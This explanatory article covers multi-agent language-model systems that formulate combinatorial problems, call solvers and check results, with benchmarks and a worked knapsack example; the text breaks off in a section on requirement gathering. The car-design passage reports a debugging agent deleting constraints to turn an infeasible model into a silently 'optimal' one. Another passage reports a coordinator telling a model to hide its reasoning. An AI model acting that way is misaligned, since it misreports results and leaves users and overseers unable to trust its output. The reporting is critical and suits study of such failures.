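# Multi-agent language-model systems for combinatorial problems: dividing the work, calling solvers and checking the results

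## Combinatorial problems, solvers and language-model agents

A combinatorial problem involves choosing among a finite but very large number of combinations, such as which nurse takes which shift, in what order a van visits its customers, or which parcels share a container. Operations research, the branch of applied mathematics concerned with such decisions, has for decades relied on solvers, which are programs that search for a solution meeting all the requirements and can sometimes prove that no better one exists. A solver needs the problem in mathematical form, which specialists have traditionally written. Since about 2022, researchers have tried using large language models to write it instead. Some of their systems use several language-model agents with separate instructions or contexts. Together, the agents read a problem in ordinary language, write the mathematics, write code that runs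 a solver, and check the results.

### Variables, constraints and objective

The mathematical statement of a problem, its formulation, has three parts. Decision variables stand for the choices, constraints are the conditions the choices must meet, and the objective is the quantity to maximise or minimise. In *Large Language Models for Operations Research*, a survey of nearly 180 publications, Xiu, Li and colleagues (2026) write the general case as minimising f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0, where x is a list of whole numbers. A solution is feasible if it meets every constraint. A feasible solution is optimal if no other feasible solution has a better objective value. An instance is a problem with particular data filled in, such as next week's nurses and shifts.

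Take a bag that holds a weight of 10 and four items: A1 (weight 6, value 30), A2 (4, 12), B1 (4, 16) and B2 (5, 15). The task is to pack the greatest value, and A1 and B2 must never travel together. Each item gets a variable that equals 1 if the item goes in and 0 if it stays out:

- maximise 30a₁ + 12a₂ + 16b₁ + 15b₂
- subject to 6a₁ + 4a₂ + 4b₁ + 5b₂ ≤ 10 (capacity)
- a₁ + b₂ ≤ 1 (A1 and B2 never together)
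- a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ each 0 or 1

Four yes-or-no choices make sixteen selections, of which ten are feasible:

| Selection | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 4 | 12 |
| B2 | 5 | 15 |
| B1 | 4 | 16 |
| A2, B2 | 9 | 27 |
| A2, B1 | 8 | 28 |
| A1 | 6 | 30 |
| B1, B2 | 9 | 31 |
| A1, A2 | 10 | 42 |
| **A1, B1** | **10** | **46** |

A1 with B1 is best, at 46. A1 and B2 together weigh 11, which already exceeds the capacity, so a formulation without the rule about them would still return 46. With a capacity of 15, however, that formulation would return A1, B1 and B2, worth 61, instead of the correct answer, A1, A2 and B1, worth 58.

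### Why listing every combination fails

Each further item doubles the number of selections. Thirty items give about a billion, and sixty give more than 10¹⁸, which would occupy a computer testing a billion selections a second for some 36 years. Many of the classical problems are also NP-hard, which implies that nobody knows a method that solves every instance in time growing only as a fixed power of its size. (Plenty of large instances are easy all the same.)

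Language models write different kinds of code as problems approach this limit. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes programs that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for matching and allocation problems. At size 10, the programs typically tried a textbook algorithm, checked the result and, if the check failed, enumerated every candidate. From size 30 upwards, the models wrote heuristics, which look for a good solution in reasonable time but don't guarantee one, and the programs' fallbacks became less sound as the instances grew.

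Exact algorithms guarantee the optimum, and they avoid full enumeration by ruling out many combinations at once. In the four-item problem, A1 yields 5 units of value per unit of weight, B1 yields 4, and A2 and B2 yield 3 each. Suppose a search has found A1 with B1, worth 46, and next considers the selections without A1. Even if items could be split, the most valuable bag would hold B1 and six units of weight at 3 each, worth 34, so the search can skip all eight selections without A1. With A1 allowed, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 30 + 16 = 46, which proves that A1 with B1 is optimal.

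### Kinds of solver

That procedure is branch-and-bound, the core of integer-programming solvers. These solvers handle problems with linear constraints and usually a linear objective, where some or all variables must be whole numbers. Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, combines branch-and-bound with cutting planes and presolve (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026, *ConstraintBench*). Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions but keep every whole-number one. Presolve simplifies the problem before the search begins.

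Constraint-programming solvers directly accept richer conditions, for example that a set of values must all differ or that two tasks may not overlap on a machine. The solver removes impossible values from each variable's range, tries one of the remaining values, works out the consequences and backtracks when a range becomes empty. CP-SAT, part of Google's OR-Tools library, combines this approach with techniques from SAT solving. A problem written in the modelling language MiniZinc can be passed to any of several solvers.

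A SAT solver answers a narrower question, whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives of which at least one must hold. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) summarises the usual method. The solver fixes one variable and derives every value that the clauses then force. When it meets a contradiction, it works out the cause, records a new clause that prevents a repetition, and jumps back to an earlier choice. The constraints of the four-item problem fit into three clauses, which require leaving out at least one item from each of these sets: {A1, B2}, {A1, A2, B1} and {A2, B1, B2}. Plain SAT has no objective, so a user would add a condition that the value be at least 46, which is satisfiable, and then at least 47, which is not.

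Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, such as the commonly used Z3, extend SAT with arithmetic and other theories, so the capacity rule can remain a sum. Graph libraries such as NetworkX supply ready-made algorithms for networks. For tasks with fast exact algorithms, such as finding shortest paths or spanning trees, one function call can replace the formulation. For finding the largest clique, the biggest group of nodes all linked to one another, the available function may be slow or only approximate.

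### What a status proves

A solver returns a status along with any solution. "Optimal" means it has proved that no feasible solution is better, and "infeasible" means it has proved that no feasible solution exists. "Feasible" means it has a solution that may or may not be the best. "Unknown" means it has neither a solution nor a proof, which *package ortools*, the documentation for an OCaml interface to CP-SAT, attributes to the solver not having run for long enough. The same interface has a status for an invalid model. Google's *Enum Status*, which covers a linear-optimisation service, adds "unbounded", which means the objective can improve without limit, often because a constraint is missing.

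According to OPTANO's *Understanding Model- and Solution-Status*, the documentation of a modelling library, the status after a time limit is "feasible" if the solver had already found a solution and "unknown" if it had not. An agent that reads "unknown" as "infeasible" will tell its user that no schedule exists when the solver ran out of time before finding one.

Tso and colleagues define the optimality gap as the difference between a solution's objective value and the optimal value, divided by the absolute value of the optimum. For A1 with A2, the gap is (46 − 42)/46, or 8.7 percent. Until a solver finishes, the optimum is unknown, so the solver uses its bound instead, which is the best value it has not yet ruled out. If its best solution so far had a value of 42 and it had ruled out only values above 50, the remaining gap would be 8, or 19 percent of 42, although the true shortfall is 4.

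The solver's guarantee applies to the program it received, meaning the code that passes it a formulation and data. If the program omits the capacity constraint, the solver returns A1, A2 and B1, with a weight of 14, a value of 58 and the status "optimal". The proof is valid for that program, but the items exceed the bag's capacity. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, therefore make the solver's guarantee conditional on a correct formulation.

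*Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) shows how often a solver reports "optimal" when the answer is wrong. Eleven general-purpose language models wrote functions that build a Gurobi model, and the evaluation software supplied the data and ran the solver. Of 6,171 evaluations, 69.1 percent gave the correct objective value. Claude Opus 4.6 reached "optimal" more often than GPT-5.5 (478 times against 470) but was correct less often (442 times against 447). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 10 of 522 "optimal" results were wrong. Most of the unsuccessful evaluations never reached "optimal". These were loud failures, which can be recognized by an error message, a missing answer or unusable output. A wrong result marked "optimal" is a silent failure because the solver status doesn't reveal the error.

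### Agents, tools and direct answers

A direct call is one request to a language model, with no tools and no further turns. A tool call is model output, in an agreed format, that names a function and its inputs; the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. A single agent is one model that works over many turns in this way. In *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model had up to eight rounds to run Python code with SAT and SMT solvers installed, read the output, revise its code and submit an answer, and each run was limited to 60 seconds. A multi-agent system divides such work among several agents, and a hand-off is the output that one agent passes to the next as input. Whether several agents do better than one is a separate question from whether any of them should use a solver.

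The usual argument for using a solver is that it keeps track of the search, recording which options remain open, detecting dead ends and undoing the choices that led to them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* that a model producing text word by word has no reliable way to keep this record, so it commits to early choices and loses track of constraints that span the whole solution.

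Direct answers get worse as problems grow, though unevenly. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) gave thirteen models scheduling problems at default settings and required a complete schedule with no tools and no written reasoning. On project scheduling, where activities share limited resources and some must precede others, GPT-5.5 returned a feasible schedule for 57 percent of instances with 30 activities, 23 percent with 60, and 4 percent with 90 or 120. On job-shop scheduling, where each job visits machines in a fixed order, its rate stayed between 96 and 100 percent at every level of difficulty. In both problems, running everything one at a time in a permitted order is always feasible, so a shortage of feasible schedules cannot explain the decline on project scheduling. Wording contributed to that decline. On the same 100 project-scheduling instances, GPT-5.5 succeeded with 82 plain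 descriptions but only 20 after Sharma and Sharma varied the names, the phrasing and the order of the constraints.

Zhang and colleagues tested models on pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both formulas correctly. GPT-5 got 79 percent of pairs right with 25 variables and 35 percent with 50, though the second figure is uncertain because only about a fifth of the runs at that size finished. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on graphs of 8 to 160 nodes, with most models below 50 percent accuracy beyond 120 nodes.

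Interacting constraints, as well as size, can make a problem difficult. Tso and colleagues tested six models on 200 tasks in ten areas of operations research. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, gave feasible answers to 65 percent of the tasks and answers within 0.1 percent of the optimum to 30.5 percent. Averaged over the models, feasibility ranged from 85 percent in facility location to 0.8 percent in crew assignment, where coverage, workload and qualification rules interact. The feasible answers were mostly good, averaging 89 to 96 percent of the optimal objective, but no model found an optimum in facility location or vehicle routing.

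Pati and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison, because the same models attempted the same 329 instances with and without tools. With tools, GPT-5.5 rose from 66.9 to 80.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended reasoning, from 18.5 to 70.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved, from 39.5 to 41.3, and GPT-OSS-120B fell by three points. The scores without tools somewhat understate the models' ability, since an instance entered the set only if at least one leading model had failed it. Models with access to a solver also did not always use it, and 60 percent of Sonnet's Python calls were brute-force loops. A solver helps only if the model can write a working program for it, and Sharma and Sharma found similarly uneven results when they let nine of their models write solver code. GPT-5.4 went from 8.5 to 39.6 percent feasible, while Llama 3.3 dropped from 10.2 to 0.6.

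Newer models weaken part of the case for delegation. Peran and colleagues found that models could answer directly only up to about 20 variables, but they tested GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and that limit now looks far too low. In *The Endless Exam* (2026), a set of 69 mathematical construction tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced a valid construction for every task without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 57 without tools and all 69 with code and web access, which also raised its overall score, a measure that includes the quality of the constructions, from about 70 to 180. A strong model may well find a valid answer alone, but it still lacks the proof a solver can supply that the answer is the best or that none exists.

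A language model can also write its own search program, but this is riskier than calling a solver. Wang and colleagues had three models write programs for 100 problems and ran them on 4,577 instances. When the models wrote their own search in Python, between 14 and 39 percent of the returned solutions failed verification, depending on the model. When they passed a formulation to CP-SAT through its Python interface, 11 to 16 percent failed.

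### From description to checked answer

Xiu and colleagues divide the work into formulation, choice of algorithm and validation. In a system of agents these become a longer sequence, with its own failure at each step:

1. **Gather the requirements and data.** An agent may overlook the rule about A1 and B2, or copy a weight of 6 as 9.
2. **Write the formulation.** It may differ from the problem described, for example by a missing constraint or a capacity with its inequality reversed. This is a formulation error.
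3. **Split the instance, if it is too large to solve whole.** Each part may have a good solution while the combined solution breaks a shared limit or misses the best total.
4. **Write the program.** Code that fails to express a correct formulation contains an implementation error. A misspelt function name stops the run, but a loop that skips the last item may not.
5. **Run the solver.** It may reach its time limit with a large gap or with no solution, and an agent may misread the status.
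6. **Check the returned solution.** A checker is code that tests the solution against the stated requirements; a critique is a language model's written judgement. Either can pass a fault, particularly one it shares with the formulation, or report a fault in something correct, which is a false rejection.
7. **Check that the program states the intended problem.** A program that minimises value by mistake returns the empty bag, which satisfies every constraint. One way to catch such errors is a probe, a deliberate change to the data followed by a new solver run, but it can miss any fault that the change does not touch. Raising the capacity from 10 to 11 would not reveal a missing rule about A1 and B2, because A1 with B1 would still win.

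## Dividing the modelling work among agents

A multi-agent system often consists of one language model running several times under different instructions. Dividing the work gives each call less to handle, since an agent that writes only constraints needs no instructions about solver code. It also produces intermediate results that software or a person can inspect. However, it adds no knowledge to the model, and each agent has to pass on its understanding of the problem in writing.

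Designers divide the work in three ways. They can divide it by stage, so that one agent formulates the problem, another writes the program and another criticises or repairs it. They can divide the formulation itself, with one agent for each type of constraint and a final agent that joins the parts. They can also use a language-model coordinator that picks the next specialist agent at every step. Many systems combine these methods.

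### The first systems, 2023 to 2024

The first version of OptiMUS, from 2023, ran on GPT-4 and had a formulator, a programmer and an evaluator. Peran and colleagues report that it beat standard prompting by more than 40 percentage points on NLP4LP, a benchmark of optimisation problems written in ordinary language. A later version, OptiMUS-0.3, also divides the problem. According to *OptSkills* (2026), it extracts the parameters, formulates the description clause by clause, writes code for the pieces, then assembles, runs and debugs the code. The system keeps a connection graph, which *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (2025) describes as a record of the dependencies between variables, constraints and parameters. In the four-item problem, such a graph would link the rule about A1 and B2 to two variables and no weights, so the agent writing that rule would not need the weights.

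*Chain-of-Experts* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the coordinator. Its "conductor" chooses among eleven specialists, including a terminology interpreter, an agent that extracts variables and a code reviewer. If the result fails, the system consults the experts again in reverse order to find the faulty step. Xiao and colleagues tested it partly on ComplexOR, a new set of problems from papers, textbooks and industry. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025) counts only 37 problems in that set, though three specialists wrote the reference formulations and checked the code on at least five test cases for each problem.

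In *COOPA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with four earlier ones, running each on eight models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2. They used 391 problems from three benchmarks and counted an answer as correct if its objective value was within 0.1 of the reference. Averaged over benchmarks and models, Chain-of-Experts scored 60.1 percent and OptiMUS about 35 percent. OptiMUS scored 48.7 percent with GPT-4.1 but 17.7 percent with the much stronger GPT-5.2, so a better model evidently does not improve every older system.

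### Dividing by stage

Dividing the modelling work into stages suits this task because each stage produces output that a different tool can test. Software can check that a formulation has all its required fields, a Python interpreter can run the program, and the solver returns a status. This helps locate a failure in the sequence, at least when the failure produces a visible error.

*OR-LLM-Agent* (2025) has the simplest such design, with three agents in a fixed order. A Math Agent turns the description into a formulation, a Code Agent turns the formulation into a Gurobi program, and a Debugging Agent steps in when the program fails. According to Li, Xu and colleagues, the design is based on the idea that models trained to reason at length can already do the mathematics and need only a simple division of the task, without elaborate prompts or a library of examples. In their runs, the system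 averaged 61.6 percent over the eight models. It scored between 62.5 and 81.3 percent on BWOR, a set of textbook problems that the system's designers had collected, but only 39 to 53 percent on ComplexLP, a set of linear and mixed-integer problems.

The system repairs a program mainly when it fails to run, and accepts the first one that runs and returns an answer, even if the formulation is wrong. Debugging can also introduce errors. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the system a car-design problem (with continuous variables, so not a combinatorial one) that asked for the best trade-offs among weight, the force on an occupant and the speed of a pillar in a side impact. The Math Agent correctly identified all three objectives. To make the problem solvable by Gurobi, the system then minimised weight alone and capped the force at 3.5 and the speed at 12. Gurobi found that no design met these constraints.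 The Debugging Agent then deleted both caps, and the system returned a single design, the lightest one, with the force at its legal maximum of 4.0.

Two of the three objectives appeared in the model only as caps, so deleting the caps replaced a visible failure with a silent one. A wider search by COOPA found no design with a force below 3.59, which suggests that the cap of 3.5 was too tight and should have been loosened instead. The developers of a competing system chose this case, and it doesn't show how often such repairs happen.

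*GraphTeam* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) uses a longer sequence of agents to answer questions about graphs. Suppose the question is whether some path visits all seven nodes of a graph exactly once. A question agent first reduces the text to four fields: the refined question, the type of graph ("undirected"), the lists of nodes and edges, and the required form of the answer. A search agent, which is retrieval software rather than a language model, then looks for a similar solved problem. If the best match scores above 0.85, it passes on that problem with its code; otherwise it passes on documentation for library functions. A coding agent writes and runs Python, retrying up to three times using its earlier code and the error messages. If every attempt fails, a reasoning agent answers without code. Finally, an answer agent puts the result, here 0, 1, 6, 3, 5, 4, 2, into the required form.

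With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, GraphTeam averaged 85.4 percent on six benchmarks, against about 46 for the same model alone and 67 for ChatDev, a general multi-agent system that consumed 5.6 times as many tokens. Li, Chu and colleagues also removed one component at a time. The drops in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Component removed | Average drop | Smallest and largest drop |
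|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 40.9 | 27.0 to 58.5 |
| Solved examples | 23.5 | 2.5 to 43.6 |
| Question agent | 21.5 | 2.2 to 36.2 |
| Reasoning agent | 6.9 | 0.6 to 34.4 |
| Retries | 4.8 | 1.0 to 10.1 |
| Answer agent | 1.4 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| Documentation | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.0 |

(The range for the coding agent leaves out GNN-AutoGL, a benchmark on deploying neural networks for graphs, where nothing works without code.)

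Running code improves results far more than any other part of the design, and a single agent can run code too. The solved examples add 23.5 points, but they come from the benchmarks' own training sets, sorted by problem type, so this gain reflects familiarity with the test more than cooperation. The question agent is the best evidence for dividing the work. It matters least on GraphInstruct, where the questions are already clear, and most on LLM4DyG, a benchmark about graphs that change over time. On tasks about the structure of whole graphs, three general agent systems did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone, which Li, Chu and colleagues attribute to agents misunderstanding the requirements during long reasoning. Almost all of the reasoning agent's benefit is on GraphWiz, and removing it lowers scores elsewhere by at most 2.6 points.

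### One agent per type of constraint

Each agent in a staged system still has to handle the whole problem at its stage. In *GALA*, Cai, Kadıoğlu and Dilkina (2025) consider this the main drawback of earlier designs and divide the formulation instead. Their system, Gala, writes MiniZinc and builds on global constraints, which are ready-made statements of common patterns. For example, *all_different* requires variables to take different values, *cumulative* limits the total resource use of tasks running at the same time, and *circuit* requires a route to form a single closed loop.

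Seven agents read the full description, each looking for one pattern. The *all_different* agent must return only MiniZinc code for that constraint and its variables, or FALSE with a brief reason. An assembler then receives the description and all the snippets. It declares the variables, renaming or merging those in the snippets, and decides which snippets to keep. It also adds the constraints that no agent covered, sets the objective, and writes the instructions for solving and output. Cai and colleagues concede that the assembler has the most complex task.

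The detectors were tested with Phi-4, a small open model. The detection rate is the share of problems with a given constraint in which the agent found it, and the false-detection rate is the share of problems without the constraint in which the agent reported it.

| Constraint | Detected (%) | Falsely detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *circuit* | 100.0 | 2.8 |
| *all_different* | 88.1 | 14.4 |
| *increasing* | 78.6 | 4.7 |
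| *global_cardinality* | 77.8 | 17.4 |
| *lex_less* | 71.4 | 6.6 |
| *count* | 67.9 | 28.3 |
| *cumulative* | 58.3 | 17.6 |

False detections accumulate because the assembler receives the output of all seven agents, even though each agent's rate looks tolerable alone. If the agents' errors were independent, the assembler would receive at least one false snippet for about 64 percent of the problems that need none of these constraints. Such problems are common, since about 70 percent of the test collection contains no global constraint.

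On 110 verified problems, Gala solved 36 with o3-mini, while a single prompt asking the model to reason step by step solved 34. With GPT-4o-mini, Gala solved 19 and the single prompt 14. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, Gala solved 9 and the single prompt 11. Cai and colleagues credit the division of the work for the improvement on the two stronger models, but the differences are too small to establish that. The paper also reports no run of the assembler without the specialists' snippets, which would show whether the specialists contribute anything.

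The idea should work best when a problem description contains several recognisable patterns that hardly interact, such as a timetable with a no-overlap rule and a limit on shifts per person. It helps less when the hard part is the objective or the choice of variables, because every snippet depends on those and the assembler decides them last.

### A coordinator or a fixed order

A coordinator is useful if different problems need different experts. A description full of hospital jargon may need a terminology expert, while the four-item problem does not. In *ORMind* (2025), a conductor prompt lists the experts and their abilities, the ones already consulted and the number of consultations left. The conductor has only to name the next expert. The version of Chain-of-Experts in *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026) chooses the next expert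 based on the problem description, the grammar of the modelling language and the experts' comments so far. It keeps the last ten comments and allows up to five experts per attempt. It stops when the program compiles and passes a check against the description, or when its attempts run out.

Researchers can also train the coordinator. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) trains one for general questions. It learned to use a planner followed by an executor for some questions and no collaboration for those that need only a remembered fact. Sometimes it handed its own role to a stronger model. In one maths problem, a small version of the coordinator told the first model to hide its reasoning, which left later models with less information to work with.

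A fixed order is enough when every problem needs the same steps and a simple test can show whether to go back. Most problems in these benchmarks fit this description, since they need a formulation, then a program, then perhaps a repair. Ordinary code can handle the exceptions. GraphTeam, for example, uses a count of failed attempts to determine when the reasoning agent takes over. A coordinator adds a model call before each step, and its choice may be wrong.

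In the re-runs by Li, Xu and colleagues, OR-LLM-Agent, which has a fixed order, beat Chain-of-Experts, which has a coordinator, with four of the eight models and lost with the other four. OR-LLM-Agent was slightly ahead on average only because Chain-of-Experts fell to 42.9 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without that model, Chain-of-Experts would be about one point ahead. The systems also differ in their prompts and number of agents, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the coordinator, but it gives no reason to use one by default.

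COOPA averaged 61.8 percent when it solved only its first formulation. That is within two points of Chain-of-Experts, OR-LLM-Agent and OptiTree, which retrieves modelling advice from a tree of known problem types. COOPA reached 64.8 percent by writing three formulations and choosing among them. How these systems divided the work seems to have mattered less than whether they re-examined the formulation before coding.

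### What a good hand-off contains

In any of these designs, an agent has only the information about the problem that its input contains. A good hand-off gives every set, parameter and variable one name that all later agents use. It labels the constraints so that an agent reporting an error can refer to a specific one. It gives units, because if one agent records the weights in grams and another records the capacity in kilograms, no item fits and the solver returns an empty bag as optimal. It also includes the words of the problem description that justify each element.

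Large tables are better left in place than copied, because each copied value can introduce an error. In one of COOPA's examples, the model copied 25 worker efficiencies into separate parameters. A hand-off can instead contain a data query, which states where the values are and how many to expect. LEAN-LLM-OPT, a system for problems whose data don't fit in a prompt, similarly leaves mechanical data handling to tools.

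Finally, the hand-off should list what the description leaves open. For the four-item problem, it might look like this:

| Element | Content | Basis in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Set | ITEMS = A1, A2, B1, B2 | "four items" |
| Parameter | weight[i] = 6, 4, 4, 5, in the same unit as capacity | item list |
| Parameter | value[i] = 30, 12, 16, 15 | item list |
| Parameter | capacity = 10 | "holds a weight of 10" |
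| Data query | read item, weight and value from the item list; expect 4 rows | item list |
| Variable | pack[i] = 1 if item i goes in, otherwise 0 | the task is to pack items |
| Objective | maximise the sum of value[i] × pack[i] | "the greatest value" |
| Constraint CAPACITY | sum of weight[i] × pack[i] ≤ capacity | "holds a weight of 10" |
| Constraint SEPARATE | pack[A1] + pack[B2] ≤ 1 | "must never travel together" |
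| Open question | Which unit of weight? | not stated |
| Assumption | there is one of each item, and items cannot be split | not stated |
| Assumption | a load of exactly 10 is allowed | not stated |

The last line matters because the best selection, A1 with B1, weighs exactly 10. If the load had to stay below 10, the best selection would be B1 with B2, and the value would drop from 46 to 31. An agent that receives only the inequality has no reason to ask whether a load of exactly 10 is allowed.

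COOPA comes closest to this format. Its software accepts a formulation only if each parameter, variable, constraint and objective has the required fields, including a quotation from the description. A fixed format also means that later stages don't have to extract results from free text. Li, Xu and colleagues found that extracting answers by text pattern substantially reduced OptiTree's accuracy with some models. But COOPA's format has no separate place for unresolved assumptions, and the model is instructed not to add fields. The template for the message to the solver agents includes the formulation but not the quotations or the original description.

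Quotations make errors easier to find but don't prevent them. One of COOPA's test problems assigns five workers to the five stations of an assembly line to "maximize the overall production capacity". The first formulation quoted that phrase correctly but maximised the sum of the workers' speeds, although the slowest station limits the line. Solving it gives an output of 28 pieces a minute instead of 5. With these data, the wrong objective happens to select the same assignment as the right one, so the assignment looks sensible and only the reported output is wrong. In this case, COOPA's own evaluation detected the faulty objective, and the next formulation corrected it.

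### What goes wrong between agents

The most common modelling error is probably leaving a requirement out of the formulation. Li, Xu and colleagues cite an error analysis for ORLM, a model fine-tuned for operations research, in which incomplete formulations made up 56.3 percent of the sampled modelling errors. Mistranslated objectives or constraints made up 30.3 percent, and misunderstandings of the text made up the remaining 13.4 percent. Dividing the work among agents creates more chances to lose requirements, because each agent hands on a summary that leaves things out. The car-design repair shows that a requirement can also disappear after an earlier agent has recorded it correctly.

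When several agents write parts of one formulation, they may state the same rule twice. An exact duplicate does not change the answer, but it can cause errors if someone later updates only one copy. Suppose two agents have each written the capacity rule with a limit of 10, and a later agent raises the limit to 15 in only one of them. The solver still enforces the limit of 10, so it reports A1 with B1, worth 46, as optimal, although A1, A2 and B1 would fit within the new limit and are worth 58. Contradictory constraints are easier to notice because the solver reports the problem as infeasible.

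Inconsistent names cause a similar problem. One agent may write the capacity rule with *pack* and another the separation rule with *take*. If the assembler declares only one of these, the program stops with an error. If it declares both but doesn't link them, the separation rule restricts variables that affect nothing else. At a capacity of 10 the answer is still right, but at 15 the solver wrongly packs A1 with B2. Cai and colleagues leave this problem to future work, proposing either a supervisor that defines the variables before the specialists start or a linking step afterwards that unifies names and removes duplicates. Defining the variables first seems safer because it avoids having to guess later which names refer to the same variable.

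Later agents also tend to inherit early mistakes, because they are instructed to build on earlier output. In GraphTeam's procedure, the coding and reasoning agents receive the question agent's four fields but not the original question, and the answer agent sees only the result and the required format. If the question agent labels a directed graph as undirected, no later agent has the text that would expose the error. Talebi (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models*, warns that early errors can propagate through the whole process. His prompts for problems with uncertain data therefore repeat the original description at each stage, alongside the previous stage's output, and a separate group of agents reviews the results. This makes the prompts longer, and an agent may still favour the neater summary over the original description.

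### How errors multiply

Suppose four agents work in sequence, and each is right 95 percent of the time when it receives correct input. If their errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. For the whole sequence to be right 95 percent of the time, each agent would have to be right about 98.7 percent of the time.

Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, and a long or ambiguous description is hard for all of them, so their errors tend to fall on the same problems. This overlap makes the sequence right more often than the calculation suggests. If each of the four stages failed on 5 percent of problems, the sequence would be right 95 percent of the time if they all failed on the same problems and 80 percent of the time if no two failed on the same problem, so independence is close to the worst case. The overlap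 also makes review less effective, because a critic that misreads the problem in the same way as the formulator will approve the formulation.

Some errors can be caught along the way. If a check after each stage found and repaired half of the errors and did no damage, the figure would rise from 81 to about 90 percent. GraphTeam's retries are such a check for programs that fail to run, and they add 4.8 points on average. But checks can also do damage. When COOPA replaced its first formulation with a later one that it rated more highly, the change helped in 181 cases and did harm in 95. Some errors also leave the result unchanged, such as a missing rule about A1 and B2 when the capacity is 10, so a benchmark that compares only objective values will count some wrong formulations as right.

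Some stages also fail much more often than others. In the ORLM analysis, code generation passed about 95 percent of the time, and the main difficulties were in the formulation. If, for illustration, the formulation is right 70 percent of the time and each of three later stages is right 95 percent of the time, then on the same assumptions as before, the whole sequence is right 60 percent of the time. Making all three later stages perfect would raise that to 70 percent, while making only the formulation perfect would raise it to 86 percent.

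## Gathering the requirements and writing the formulation

Most benchmarks supply a complete problem description, but clients usually don't, so whoever formulates the problem has to notice what is missing as well as translate what the client wrote.

### From a description to a formulation

An agent should first identify the decisions, because every constraint is about them, and then the data and the objective. It also has to separate the client's hard rules, which every acceptable solution must meet, from preferences, which the client would give up for a large enough gain elsewhere. It should add anything the text leaves unclear to the hand-off's list of open questions.

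Some requirements go unstated because people take them for granted. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maximum-flow problem, in which the goal is to find how much water a network of reservoirs can carry from a source to a destination. GPT-4o-mini left out the condition that water entering an intermediate reservoir must also leave it, but included it once the prompt named the problem type. Opt-Verifier therefore uses one agent to record the problem's type, variant and specific conditions before another agent writes the formulation. Without that record, accuracy fell from 45 to 34 percent on IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems, and the number of correct answers fell from 15 to 12 on the 19 problems in a version of ComplexOR. Removing the record also weakened one of the system's later checks, so the formulation step doesn't account for the whole drop.

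A language model cannot infer a client's policy from general knowledge the way it can infer how water behaves. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory with 15,000 production hours and a demand for 1,000 units. The hours are clearly an upper limit, but the demand figure leaves open whether the factory must deliver all 1,000 units on time or may deliver some late.

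They turn this idea into a definition. Let P be everything the client has stated so far, B(P) the set of plausible business situations consistent with it, and φ(P, c) the structure of the formulation that fits situation c. The description is complete if

|{φ(P, c) : c ∈ B(P)}| = 1,

which means that every plausible reading leads to the same variables, constraints and objective. If two readings lead to different formulations, the agent needs to ask.

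### A rule or a preference

Suppose the client writes "A1 and B2 should not go together" instead of "must never travel together". "Should" can express a rule or a wish. A hard rule is the constraint used so far, a₁ + b₂ ≤ 1. A preference needs an extra variable s, which marks a load containing both items, and a penalty p for such a load:

- maximise 30a₁ + 12a₂ + 16b₁ + 15b₂ − ps
- subject to a₁ + b₂ ≤ 1 + s, with s equal to 0 or 1, and the capacity constraint as before

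If p is positive, the solver sets s to 1 only when both items go in. How much the choice matters depends on the capacity:

| Capacity | Best load under the hard rule | Best load with no rule | Penalty at which the two loads tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A1, B1 (46) | A1, B1 (46) | the loads are the same |
| 15 | A1, A2, B1 (58) | A1, B1, B2 (61) | 3 |
| 19 | A1, A2, B1 (58) | all four (73) | 15 |

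At a capacity of 19, a penalty of 10 would put all four items in the bag, while the hard rule would leave B2 behind.

A penalty is not a safe compromise for an agent that is unsure which version to use, because it can hide a conflict between requirements. If the client has separately promised to deliver both A1 and B2 in this bag, the hard rule makes the problem infeasible, which exposes the conflict. With a penalty, the solver returns a load containing both items and marks it "optimal", and the client learns of the conflict only if the agent reports the value of s.

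The agent should avoid optimisation terms when it questions the client. It can ask, "Would you ever accept a load with both A1 and B2? If so, how much more would that load have to be worth?" The first answer determines whether the constraint is hard or soft, and the second gives the penalty if it is soft. If the agent instead asks, "Is this a hard or a soft constraint?", it leaves the client to do the agent's job. Asking for the reason can also help, because two chemicals that react must never share a bag, whereas two fragile items might do so at some extra risk. If there is more than one bag, the agent also has to ask whether "together" means in the same bag or on the same journey.

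### How well agents ask

Ge and colleagues measured requirement gathering separately from the modelling that follows it. They took 100 complete problem descriptions, kept the setting and the numbers, and removed about half of the facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions that couldn't be inferred from the remaining text. They removed 178 facts in total. A language model playing the client was given these facts but answered only what the agent asked.

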